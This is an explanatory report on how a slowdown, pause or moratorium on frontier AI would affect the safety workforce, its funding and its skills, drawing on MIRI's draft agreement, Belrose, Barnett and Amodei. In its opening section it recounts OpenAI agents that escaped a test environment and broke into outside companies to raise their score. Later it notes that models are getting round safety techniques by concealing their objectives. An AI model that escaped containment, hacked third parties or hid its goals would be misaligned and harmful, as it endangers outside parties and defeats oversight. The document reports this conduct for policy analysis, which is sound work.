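# What a slowdown or moratorium on frontier AI would do to safety expertise

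## Who does AI safety work and what a slowdown would restrict

A slowdown or moratorium on frontier AI would deliberately limit how fast companies build more capable AI systems, or stop them from building such systems at all. The usual argument for one is that people working on AI safety need more time. Few writers have directly addressed whether those people would still be in the field, and still be good at their work, after a year or five years of restriction. Safety expertise is the skills and knowledge needed to evaluate, secure and align advanced AI systems, some of it held by people and teams and some in written records.

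A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability. The definition is relative, so a model falls behind the frontier if others improve and it does not. Very few organisations can build one. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies put most of their technical effort into capability research, which aims to make models more powerful.

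An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what safety staff do. The company was measuring how well its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) could attack software. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to raise their score.

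Evaluating means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves, which is what OpenAI had set out to do. A typical task is to give an agent real software with known flaws and record which ones it exploits. Securing means containing a model and protecting it from thieves and attackers. In this case, that meant finding and closing the hole through which the agents had left. Aligning means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. Because the agents pursued a score rather than the measurement OpenAI wanted, an alignment researcher would look for a change in training that stops the cheating, and would then have to check that the model hadn't learned to cheat less visibly.

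### How many people, and who employs them

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the newest full count of the field, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The technical figure matters more here because it covers the people who evaluate, secure and align AI systems.

McAleese listed every technical safety organisation he knew of, 67 of them active. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its size. At the large companies, he counted only teams working full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Readers objected that this was too strict. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in McAleese's list. Another noticed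 that his figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the present count might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese called that a good observation, but attributed part of the increase to a change in his model.

China is probably one of the gaps. The technical list includes only one Chinese group, with ten people at Peking University. But EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026 alone, with the research groups concentrated in universities.

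Estimates disagree most about how many safety staff the AI companies employ. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, she found about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15. Six months of hiring cannot explain a gap that large, so the two must be counting different things. Mentat points out that the column gives its figure without defining "safety".

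The choice between them changes the estimate of who employs the field. McAleese grouped his organisations by research topic. The table below groups them by type of employer, first using his figures and then replacing those for the companies Olson covered with her total of 373. A few placements are judgement calls.

| Employer | McAleese's count | Share | With Olson's company figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
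| Frontier AI developers | 90 | 15% | 378 | 42% |
| Other companies | 73 | 12% | 73 | 8% |
| Non-profits | 259 | 43% | 259 | 29% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% | 131 | 15% |
| Public institutes | 51 | 8% | 51 | 6% |
| Total | 604 | | 892 | |

The total is small either way. Doubling McAleese's figure gives only about 1,200 people, and the 21 per cent annual growth he fitted to his data would have added only about 160 in the fifteen months since his count. It is unclear whether the frontier developers employ about a seventh of the field or closer to half. The second column seems the better measure of expertise, because someone who works full-time to stop a deployed model from helping with cyberattacks has relevant skills, whether or not they publish research. But that count rests on one columnist's estimate.

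### Who pays

Safety staff at the frontier developers depend on their employers for salary, computing power, and access to unreleased models. The money comes from investors and customers, and a halt would threaten that income, though perhaps not quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes from the company's stock market prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and was bringing in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A few hundred safety salaries would be a small fraction of that sum. But the prospectus also shows about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and a company that had to meet those without new models to sell might consider cutting all its other costs, including safety staff.

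Governments fund the public institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute is by far the largest in the technical count, with 50 people. Salaries at these institutes do not depend on AI revenue, but the institutes cannot build frontier models themselves, so they need AI companies' models to test.

Non-profits are legally independent of the AI industry, but their funding is less so. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its escaped agents. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market. Stan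 concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the valuations of frontier AI companies.

Anthropic has since listed, at $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Little of this has reached anyone yet, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Safety research will compete with global health and animal welfare for whatever they give.

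A restriction that cut the value of AI companies could shrink the donations that might otherwise have supported safety researchers during it. Funders have begun to worry about a crash, though not specifically about a moratorium. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's big individual donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One person Chen consulted relayed a 10 per cent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether a crash would matter, since safety funding might be much less useful if AI had stalled. That objection is weaker for a legal halt than for a market crash, because the purpose of a halt is to get safety work done while it lasts.

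University groups are funded by public research grants, charity and their institutions' own budgets, and depend the least of the four on how well AI companies do. Many of them work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep running whatever happens to the company that made them. Some companies also support outside researchers in kind. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 each in credits for safety research on open-weight models, but the credits are for the company's own training service and can be used only while that service is running.

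### What the proposals would restrict

"Pause" and "slowdown" cover at least five different measures. None is law anywhere in the general form described here, so what each would still allow has to be inferred from its terms.

A slowdown, or pacing, makes frontier capabilities improve more slowly without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan of this type in November 2026. Every kind of safety work could continue on both new and old models, and evaluators would have more time with each model before the next arrived.

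A timed pause stops the training of more capable models until a fixed date. The best-known request for one, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked for six months. Existing models would be frozen, meaning that people could still use and study them but no one could train a stronger one. Testers could keep probing these models, and security staff could keep hardening the systems around them. It is less clear how a pause would apply to alignment work, because much of it consists of further training. The drafters would have to decide whether a team could retrain a frozen model to cheat less if that also made the model better at its job. The evaluation of new, stronger models would certainly stop, so no one could directly check whether safety methods that work on today's systems also work on the next ones.

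An open-ended moratorium, such as the one in the draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would allow much the same work on frozen models as a six-month pause, depending on what other limits came with it. Researchers and funders can plan around six months, but a halt that lasts until someone shows that stronger systems can be controlled has no set end date, although it would make safety research the only way to resume development.

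A cap on training compute forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. Smaller runs would remain legal, so safety researchers could still train a small model to lie and test whether their methods catch it, an approach already common in academic research. They could also study larger existing models, unless the rule also limited running them. The cap would restrict alignment research that needs large training runs, nearly all of which is done at frontier developers.

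A ban on some kinds of research is the measure most likely to make safety work unlawful, because safety research overlaps with the research a ban would target. One project Thinking Machines Lab would like to fund would train models in defensive computer security, such as detecting intrusions, while improving their offensive skills as little as possible. Its purpose is safety, but it works by making a model more capable in one area. Evaluation raises a similar problem, because testers must elicit a model's most dangerous performance to learn how dangerous it is. A narrow ban could exempt such work, but a broad ban, or one vague enough to worry lawyers, might end it.

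### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States has no binding restriction on frontier training, though several bills are before Congress. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, and after the July breach OpenAI temporarily halted its own model training, as Axios reports.

On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that launched with 1,134 signatures and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several heads of safety teams. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks only that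 the US government support international work on the technical means and rules that would let governments and companies "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter asks for a way to slow AI development, but it asks nobody to pause or slow down now, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Stan adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will accept other forms of pacing only if the whole industry does. Opponents of a slowdown cite the share of the stock market that now depends on AI, which Axios puts at roughly 40 per cent, and the risk of China taking the lead.

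The letter calls for the option to "buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It does not discuss who would do that work during that time, or what they would need to stay good at it.

### Knowledge that can be stored and knowledge that cannot

How a slowdown would affect safety expertise depends partly on what kind of knowledge that expertise is. Explicit knowledge can be written down, stored and copied. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and that written records don't fully capture. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, while knowing from the feel of the dough that it needs another five minutes is tacit. A baker who stops baking for ten years still has the recipe but may lose that feel for the dough.

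Safety work relies on both recorded and tacit knowledge. The code for a hacking test can be stored throughout a moratorium, but researchers may lose their sense of when a model's good score looks wrong and where to look for the trick. Benaich makes a related point when asking whether AI agents could acquire scientific judgement, which may require learning from the alternatives, failures and decisions that published papers leave out. No one has measured how much safety expertise is tacit.

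The dispute is over whether a halt to building stronger AI would leave society with more or fewer people able to judge whether it was safe to start again. If most safety expertise is explicit, or if frozen models give researchers enough practice to maintain the rest, a halt would do the field little harm and may give it the time its researchers have been asking for. If most of the expertise is tacit and comes from working with each new generation of models, a halt could erode the ability it was meant to give people time to develop. An intermediate view is that the outcome depends on how the restriction is written and who continues to fund safety work.

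## The case that a halt would drain safety expertise

Critics of a pause argue that research would get worse, that companies would lose money and staff, or that the halt would never end. They seldom say outright that a pause would drain safety expertise, though that conclusion follows more easily from some of these claims than from others.

### Learning from real models

Nora Belrose makes the argument about research in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for an online debate about pausing AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, and the argument is about models of that level.

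Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. Belrose thinks alignment improves in the same way, and that a pause would break this loop by restricting researchers to models "no more powerful than GPT-4". Belrose considered GPT-4 well aligned already, so on this view researchers would learn little from correcting it further.

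Belrose argues that alignment research could not continue if capability research stopped, because the two are "almost inseparable". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It turned text generators that were hard to control into assistants that were both more helpful and less harmful.

Belrose's evidence is the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued on internet forums and ran toy experiments. Belrose says that MIRI, then at the forefront of this theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed, and thinks other research from the period has aged just as badly. Belrose argues that a pause would bring another "winter", in which "plausible-sounding-but-false speculations become entrenched as orthodoxy" because no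 experiment could refute them.

Belrose is describing the quality of research, not the number of researchers. It takes a small inference to get from there to a loss of expertise. If people develop judgement about models by being surprised by them, five years without surprises would leave them with less judgement, even if they all kept their jobs.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, though, because researchers then had no capable model, whereas a pause would leave them with a frozen one. *We're not ready*, an essay from the same period, argues that people could "already learn a huge amount" about alignment from existing models. A halt today would freeze models far stronger than GPT-4. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, it is hard to argue that researchers would have nothing left to correct.

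But the escape also supports Belrose's argument, since nobody could have studied such agents if training had stopped in 2023. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, asks whether a few years of experiments on the older model GPT-4o could have produced techniques to prevent the escape. The commenter doesn't know the answer but considers the question a very important crux.

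New generations of models seem to bring new problems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warns that its ability to measure how aligned the models are "may decline as a result".

A long halt could make the next advance in AI unusually large. Belrose expects chips to keep improving, with performance per dollar doubling every two and a half years, or rising sixteenfold in ten. If the halt ended all at once, developers could put the whole gain into their next models, causing the sudden leap in AI power that Belrose worries about. Safety researchers would then face the largest jump of their careers when they had the least recent practice.

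### Where the money comes from

Safety teams at frontier developers depend on the revenue and investment that better models attract. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, another 2026 post, explains why someone wary of these companies might still see the appeal of one that sells increasingly capable models and puts much of the surplus into studying them.

The research the post describes is expensive because it takes engineers and computing power as well as safety researchers. For example, models from almost every company answer "octopus" when asked for their favourite animal in one word. To find out why, researchers would have to rerun parts of the training with small changes and see when the answer shifts. The post proposes doing the same for more important behaviours, such as lying or resisting shutdown.

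The claim that a halt would end this work is an inference that the post does not make. Anthropic's prospectus gives it some support. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to have its models help build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A halt would forbid that plan. One commenter on the post imagines a company getting through a multi-year pause by firing three-quarters of its staff and selling access to open-source models, but doesn't say whether the safety team would stay.

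A halt would also affect outside groups. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's share price limits the giving expected from it.

However, the research may not need frontier-sized budgets. The post offers a weak guess that GPT-4-level models could answer most of these questions for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Layoffs also wouldn't stop all of the work, because models already do some of it. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A frozen model could keep doing that, although someone would still have to be able to judge its quality.

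### What a halt would do to one researcher's pay

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post from the 2023–24 debate, argues that if one company paused voluntarily, the people training its frontier models would lose their main task, and some might lose their jobs. They have high status and rare skills, so they could threaten to join a rival that was still training. Managers who foresaw this would have a strong incentive never to pause. Many AI company staff also receive much of their pay in shares, and a commenter adds that this makes matters worse, because the shares' value depends on future profits that would shrink if capability work stopped.

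OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* splits the total into £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. The table shows what would happen to the pay of a researcher on the average package if a halt cut the value of the shares by 80 per cent. The 80 per cent fall is an assumption, and the average covers all staff, not only researchers.

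| | Before the halt | After an 80% fall in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £0.79m | £0.79m |
| Shares | £1.53m | £0.31m |
| Total | £2.32m | £1.10m |

Before the halt, this researcher could easily have turned down £1.5 million from an investment firm. Afterwards, OpenAI would be paying £1.1 million, £400,000 less than the firm. But BriefTea gives £1.1 million as the office's average for the year before, so the halt would only have returned the researcher's pay to that level.

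The sums at Anthropic are larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the average employee's equity at $43.9 million, before tax and the cost of exercising options. The value of these holdings swings widely even without a halt. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That fall cut the average holding by about $12 million on paper.

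Richer staff may be at least as likely to leave as poorer ones. When Anthropic went public, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether sudden wealth would make people quit. Many already had money, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. Someone who has already sold shares can afford to do safety research for less pay or to stop working.

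The incentive argument was also about capability staff at a company that paused alone. Applying it to safety staff under a general halt is an inference, and the argument does not fit that case perfectly. If the halt bound every company, no rival could lawfully offer work on training frontier models, so staff would have less reason to change employers. The remaining danger is that they would leave AI altogether.

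One commenter replies that software companies often move staff between very different teams, sometimes many at once. The commenter adds that the people who keep the servers running mostly don't care what the servers are for, and that good researchers probably have safety projects in mind that they never had time for. The post's author doubts that a large company could do this in days or weeks, and suggests giving every employee a "pause role" in advance.

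Another commenter thinks reassignment would work only at companies that already devoted dozens of per cent of their effort to safety. Olson estimates that 3.4 per cent of frontier developers' employees work full-time on safety. If that is even roughly right, the developers do not meet this standard.

### Newcomers, and a halt with no end date

A halt could also shrink the field by discouraging people from joining it, though this too is an inference, since none of these critics develops the point. One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* comes close, saying that AI talent is scarce because no more than a few thousand people have ever had access to large computing clusters. If people learn the skills by using such clusters, a ban on large training runs would leave fewer places to learn them.

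A halt could have a large effect even if nobody resigned. At the growth rate McAleese fitted, the 600 or so technical safety researchers in his count would grow to about 1,560 in five years. If a halt only stopped that growth, the field would have about 960 fewer people than it otherwise would. Student numbers in nuclear engineering after the phase-outs offer one way to test whether restrictions deter people from entering a field.

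Newcomers would presumably care how long the halt would last. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose, saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal limits with no fixed end date would hold advanced AI back by more than ten years.

Barnett thinks a temporary pause would tend to be extended by default. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, so a government that demanded proof of safety would not get it in six months, and perhaps not for decades. Meanwhile, computing power would accumulate, so AI capabilities would jump further when the halt ended, making the decision to lift it more frightening. Barnett cites as a precedent Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Another participant replied that regulators needn't wait for a general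 proof, because they could permit particular kinds of AI as experts came to understand them.

A long halt would affect careers, though Barnett does not discuss this. A researcher could wait out a six-month pause, but someone who started a doctorate at 25, at the beginning of a ten-year halt, would be 35 before anyone could lawfully train a stronger model. Many people would choose another subject, and funders would struggle to justify grants for work that might never be used. Ending the halt would require people who could judge whether a new system was safe, so losing them might prolong it, which could cause more of them to leave.

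### Who would keep learning during a halt

Critics in 2026 also worry about who would still have a reason to build new models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation between its author and a contributor to Anima Labs who goes by antra. The author supported a pause at first and came away less sure, but describes the conversation as casual and not especially rigorous.

Antra argues that AI is unusually hard to ban because it is useful even in secret. A weapon of mass destruction gives its owner little unless others know about it, but a hidden AI can earn money or gain power straight away, so "the reward for defection is insanely large". Antra expects someone to break any limit on training within three to four years.

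In the comments, a critic of the pause adds that lawful research would depend on committees, which decide more slowly and less well than companies under market pressure. The critic also expects that once the leading companies stop, skilled people who now stay out of the race because they cannot catch up will join covert projects.

The critics are thinking mainly of people who build AI, but if they are right, the newest knowledge of how stronger models behave would build up in secret projects, where few people would use it to make AI safer and no one would publish it. Safety researchers who obeyed the law would fall behind in understanding the systems they were supposed to judge.

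A defender of the pause replies that nobody can hide a data centre that draws several gigawatts. The critic answers that research into more efficient designs needs far less power and could be hidden. Neither offers evidence. The defender also denies that a pause cuts researchers off from reality: "You can still run experiments, just with a fixed capabilities ceiling."

### What would have to be true

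If Belrose is right that researchers learn mainly from new models, expertise would decay during a halt even if they all stayed and funding continued. Otherwise, the case for a drain depends on people leaving the field or never entering it, and a six-month halt is probably too short for either to do much damage. More people would also have to leave safety work than moved into it from capability research.

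| Condition | Who argues for it |
|---|---|
| Researchers need new, stronger models to stay skilled | Belrose, about GPT-4-level models |
| Safety budgets would fall once frontier progress stopped | Inferred; *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* argues only that revenue can pay for the research |
| Safety staff would leave the field when their shares lost value | Inferred from *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, which concerns capability staff |
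| Fewer people would enter the field | Inferred |
| The halt would last for years | Barnett; the effect on careers is inferred |
| Covert projects would gain the newest knowledge | Inferred from antra's argument in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* |
| Departures would outnumber transfers from capability research | Inferred; the reply about reassignment points the other way |

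## The case that a halt would preserve and build safety expertise

Supporters of a halt say little more about the safety workforce than its critics do. They argue that alignment will take longer than a race allows. But extra time helps only if people use it to work on alignment, so the argument depends on the safety field surviving the halt and growing during it.

The most detailed plan comes from MIRI, which worked mainly on technical alignment until it turned to policy in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until they could do so safely.

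### Why its authors want a long halt

Scher and colleagues think alignment is hard because nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand. Training sets billions or trillions of numbers automatically, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues also think the field is very young, since it hasn't solved even much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving answers that developers tried to block, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users.

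They expect far tougher problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. This suggests an answer to Belrose, although they don't frame it as one. If they are right, nobody could learn by correcting such a failure, so expertise would have to come from slower work, such as theory, small experiments and long study of weaker models.

In the authors' view, a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they designed the agreement to last for decades if necessary. An earlier MIRI paper goes further. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call for a moratorium that lasts as long as it has to, "be that years, decades, or centuries". (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett who warned that a pause might never end.)

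Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt that include an alignment field with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems" and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. A field can build such a record only if it keeps or replaces its people for at least that long. A consensus would mean little without enough independent experts to challenge the methods first. Scher and colleagues don't discuss how the field would last that long, but their plan for ending the halt assumes that it would.

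### What researchers could still do

The draft limits training by the amount of computation it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

| Size of training run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight | Allowed without oversight |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
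| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares this hardware to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory could train a small, deliberately flawed model every week without asking permission.

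For a larger run, a team would have to show officials its code and data, get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only techniques on an official whitelist. The whitelist would be a serious obstacle for alignment researchers, because a new method for making models more honest would not be on the list when they first wanted to try it. The agreement's technical body could grant exemptions (the draft's example is safety evaluations), but either the US or China could veto them.

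Limits on computation alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Article VIII therefore also restricts research on training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce its computing needs, on ways of training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

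The article doesn't name alignment research as either restricted or permitted. Most alignment research would presumably be legal, because the restrictions apply only to work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The hard cases would be new methods that, like reinforcement learning from human feedback, make models both safer and more useful.

An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have restricted any improvement to frontier methods that raised capabilities or efficiency. The November version covers only large improvements, which leaves more room for safety work. But seven months later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still left open which research to ban.

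Governments would also promise not to support banned research, and the draft counts teaching and publishing as support. If officials interpreted the ban broadly, people entering the safety field could struggle to get parts of their training.

### Who would be monitored, and who would pay them

Scher and colleagues believe governments could enforce the research ban because so few people have the skills to break it, probably "thousands or tens of thousands". They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

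Article IX suggests that officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their employment, and place auditors in organisations that might secretly resume it. The interviews and tracking could extend to people in adjacent areas, which would probably include alignment. A safety researcher who had never worked on capabilities might therefore be monitored too.

Scher's later paper lists 28 possible verification methods, including reviewing research plans in advance and papers before publication, installing monitoring software on work computers, using lie detectors and running sting operations. Scher says some may prove undesirable. Many safety researchers might accept such scrutiny for the sake of a halt they believed in, but others might choose a career without it, and Scher doesn't estimate how many.

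The agreement does not guarantee anyone a job, and its authors acknowledge that it may leave some experts unemployed. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, as evidence that incentives can help keep such experts away from forbidden research. But they mention it only as a precedent, and none of the agreement's articles on research creates an equivalent for AI.

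The earlier text at least invited countries to contribute voluntarily to alignment and interpretability research, but the equivalent paragraph of the November draft omits this. The authors' staged plan has the world turn its capacity to problems such as alignment once the halt is in force, but they don't say who would pay. Any retention programme would need a separate agreement or national funding.

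### How a halt could enlarge the field

A halt could make knowledge about individual models last longer. Suppose a team takes two years to work out how a model represents deception, while its maker releases a new model every six months. By the time the team finishes, the model is four generations old. Some of the findings will apply to the newest model, but the team will have to do more work to learn which ones. Under a halt, the model would still be current, and the next team could build on the results. This argument follows from MIRI's proposal, although the proposal doesn't include it.

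This works only if researchers can keep using the frozen models. The draft assumes that existing models are safe to run and that only training needs strict control. But Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well. Anthropic already tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research. A halt starting now might therefore have to restrict access to the most capable models, which safety researchers would most want to study. The draft also requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

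A halt could also make capability researchers available for safety work. Barnett and Scher come closest to proposing this when they ask how governments could steer key researchers towards safer activities. They also expect many more people to work on the problems of a long moratorium once a short pause has begun.

Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If the number of people fell in proportion, at least 4,500 of the 5,000 technical staff would need other work. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers, so the safety field would roughly double if one in eight of those 4,500 joined it.

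Not all the researchers who moved to safety would be good at it. Someone who has spent years making training more efficient knows how to run large experiments, which is useful to a safety team, but may have little practice in judging whether a model is hiding something. There may also be fewer people to transfer than calculated. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. In that case, a halt would mainly free computing power and AI labour.

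Training newcomers is the slowest way to enlarge the field. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031. Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts with median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate its own research. A funder who believed the earlier dates would have little reason to pay for the doctorate, and the student might do better to take a job right away. A long halt would give the student time to finish and use the training. This is also an inference, though the draft recommends investing in education and recruitment for safety research before any agreement exists.

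At McAleese's growth rate, the field would have about 4,000 technical researchers after a ten-year halt. But the field grew that fast while AI was improving quickly and attracting a lot of money. A halt would give newcomers more time to train while removing part of what drew people to the field.

### A halt that outlasts careers

A halt of several decades would also outlast the careers of many people who were in the field when it began. A researcher who was training frontier models at 35 when the halt began would be 65 after thirty years. Most of the people deciding whether to resume would have worked only with frozen models, and many of their teachers might have as well.

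Frozen models would limit the damage from turnover among researchers, because each new group could repeat the last group's experiments. Researchers would find it harder to pass on the experience of managing a very large training run and noticing when it starts to go wrong, since nobody could lawfully do one. The people who resumed development would have to relearn how to do this on the first new systems, when mistakes might be most dangerous.

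Barnett and Scher suggest that during a long moratorium, countries might run a single international project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously. They also expect the range of permitted AI work to widen as understanding improves. The project could preserve skills that people would lose if they worked only with frozen models, but only for the people it employed. It would also mean that frontier development had not completely stopped.

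### Whether the plan has an exit

Some critics of the MIRI agreement say it has no exit plan. They prefer an approach called Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as the best course of action the AI Futures Project could devise. Supporters of Plan A also want governments to control the race. They would then let developers build stronger models as long as the developers could show that the models were under control, and use those models for safety research.

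Besides asking for an end date, these critics think a research ban would slow the alignment work needed to end the halt. Alignment researchers need time, but also capable models to study, computing power, money and talented colleagues. The MIRI agreement provides time but doesn't guarantee the rest.

Defenders of the agreement reply that it creates a body with the power to change the rules. That body could allow a stronger system once researchers made a credible case that it was safe. Defenders see little value in fixing the criteria now, because the people who make the decision later will know more. They add that a safety team held back by a lack of computing power could ask for more, and independent researchers could check whether the team needed it.

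Earlier treaties give this reply some support. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined a group of arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets particular criteria for ending the whole treaty. The MIRI draft, which has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years, is not unusual by that standard.

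Finke nevertheless thinks an AI agreement should include a plan for lifting its limits. One option is to let a council of AI safety experts decide when to relax them, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. The fixed period would give students and funders at least one date to plan around.

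The defenders' reply is stronger on the procedure for ending a halt than on whether enough people would be able to use it. Under the MIRI draft, the US and China would both have to agree to any amendment, so anyone arguing for resuming would have to persuade both governments. Each government would need experts it trusted to judge a kind of system that nobody had lawfully built for years, perhaps decades.

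## The case that the design of the restriction decides the outcome

Critics and supporters of a halt often have different halts in mind. Belrose feared one that would leave researchers with no new models to learn from, while Scher and colleagues drafted one that would keep small experiments legal. Other writers think a restriction could help or harm safety work, depending on terms such as what researchers may still do, when it begins and who runs it. They write mostly about the progress of safety research rather than researchers' careers, so the workforce consequences below are this report's inferences unless attributed to a writer.

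### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks AI companies to slow down but keep developing models. He wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each new model, and to let embedded outside evaluators check that they have.

Two things convinced him. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. And after OpenAI's agents escaped, he concluded that a more capable but equally misaligned group could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend it on alignment. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him because he thinks models were then too weak to teach researchers much.

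*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. As Lifland (2026) describes it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they licensed, would also test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

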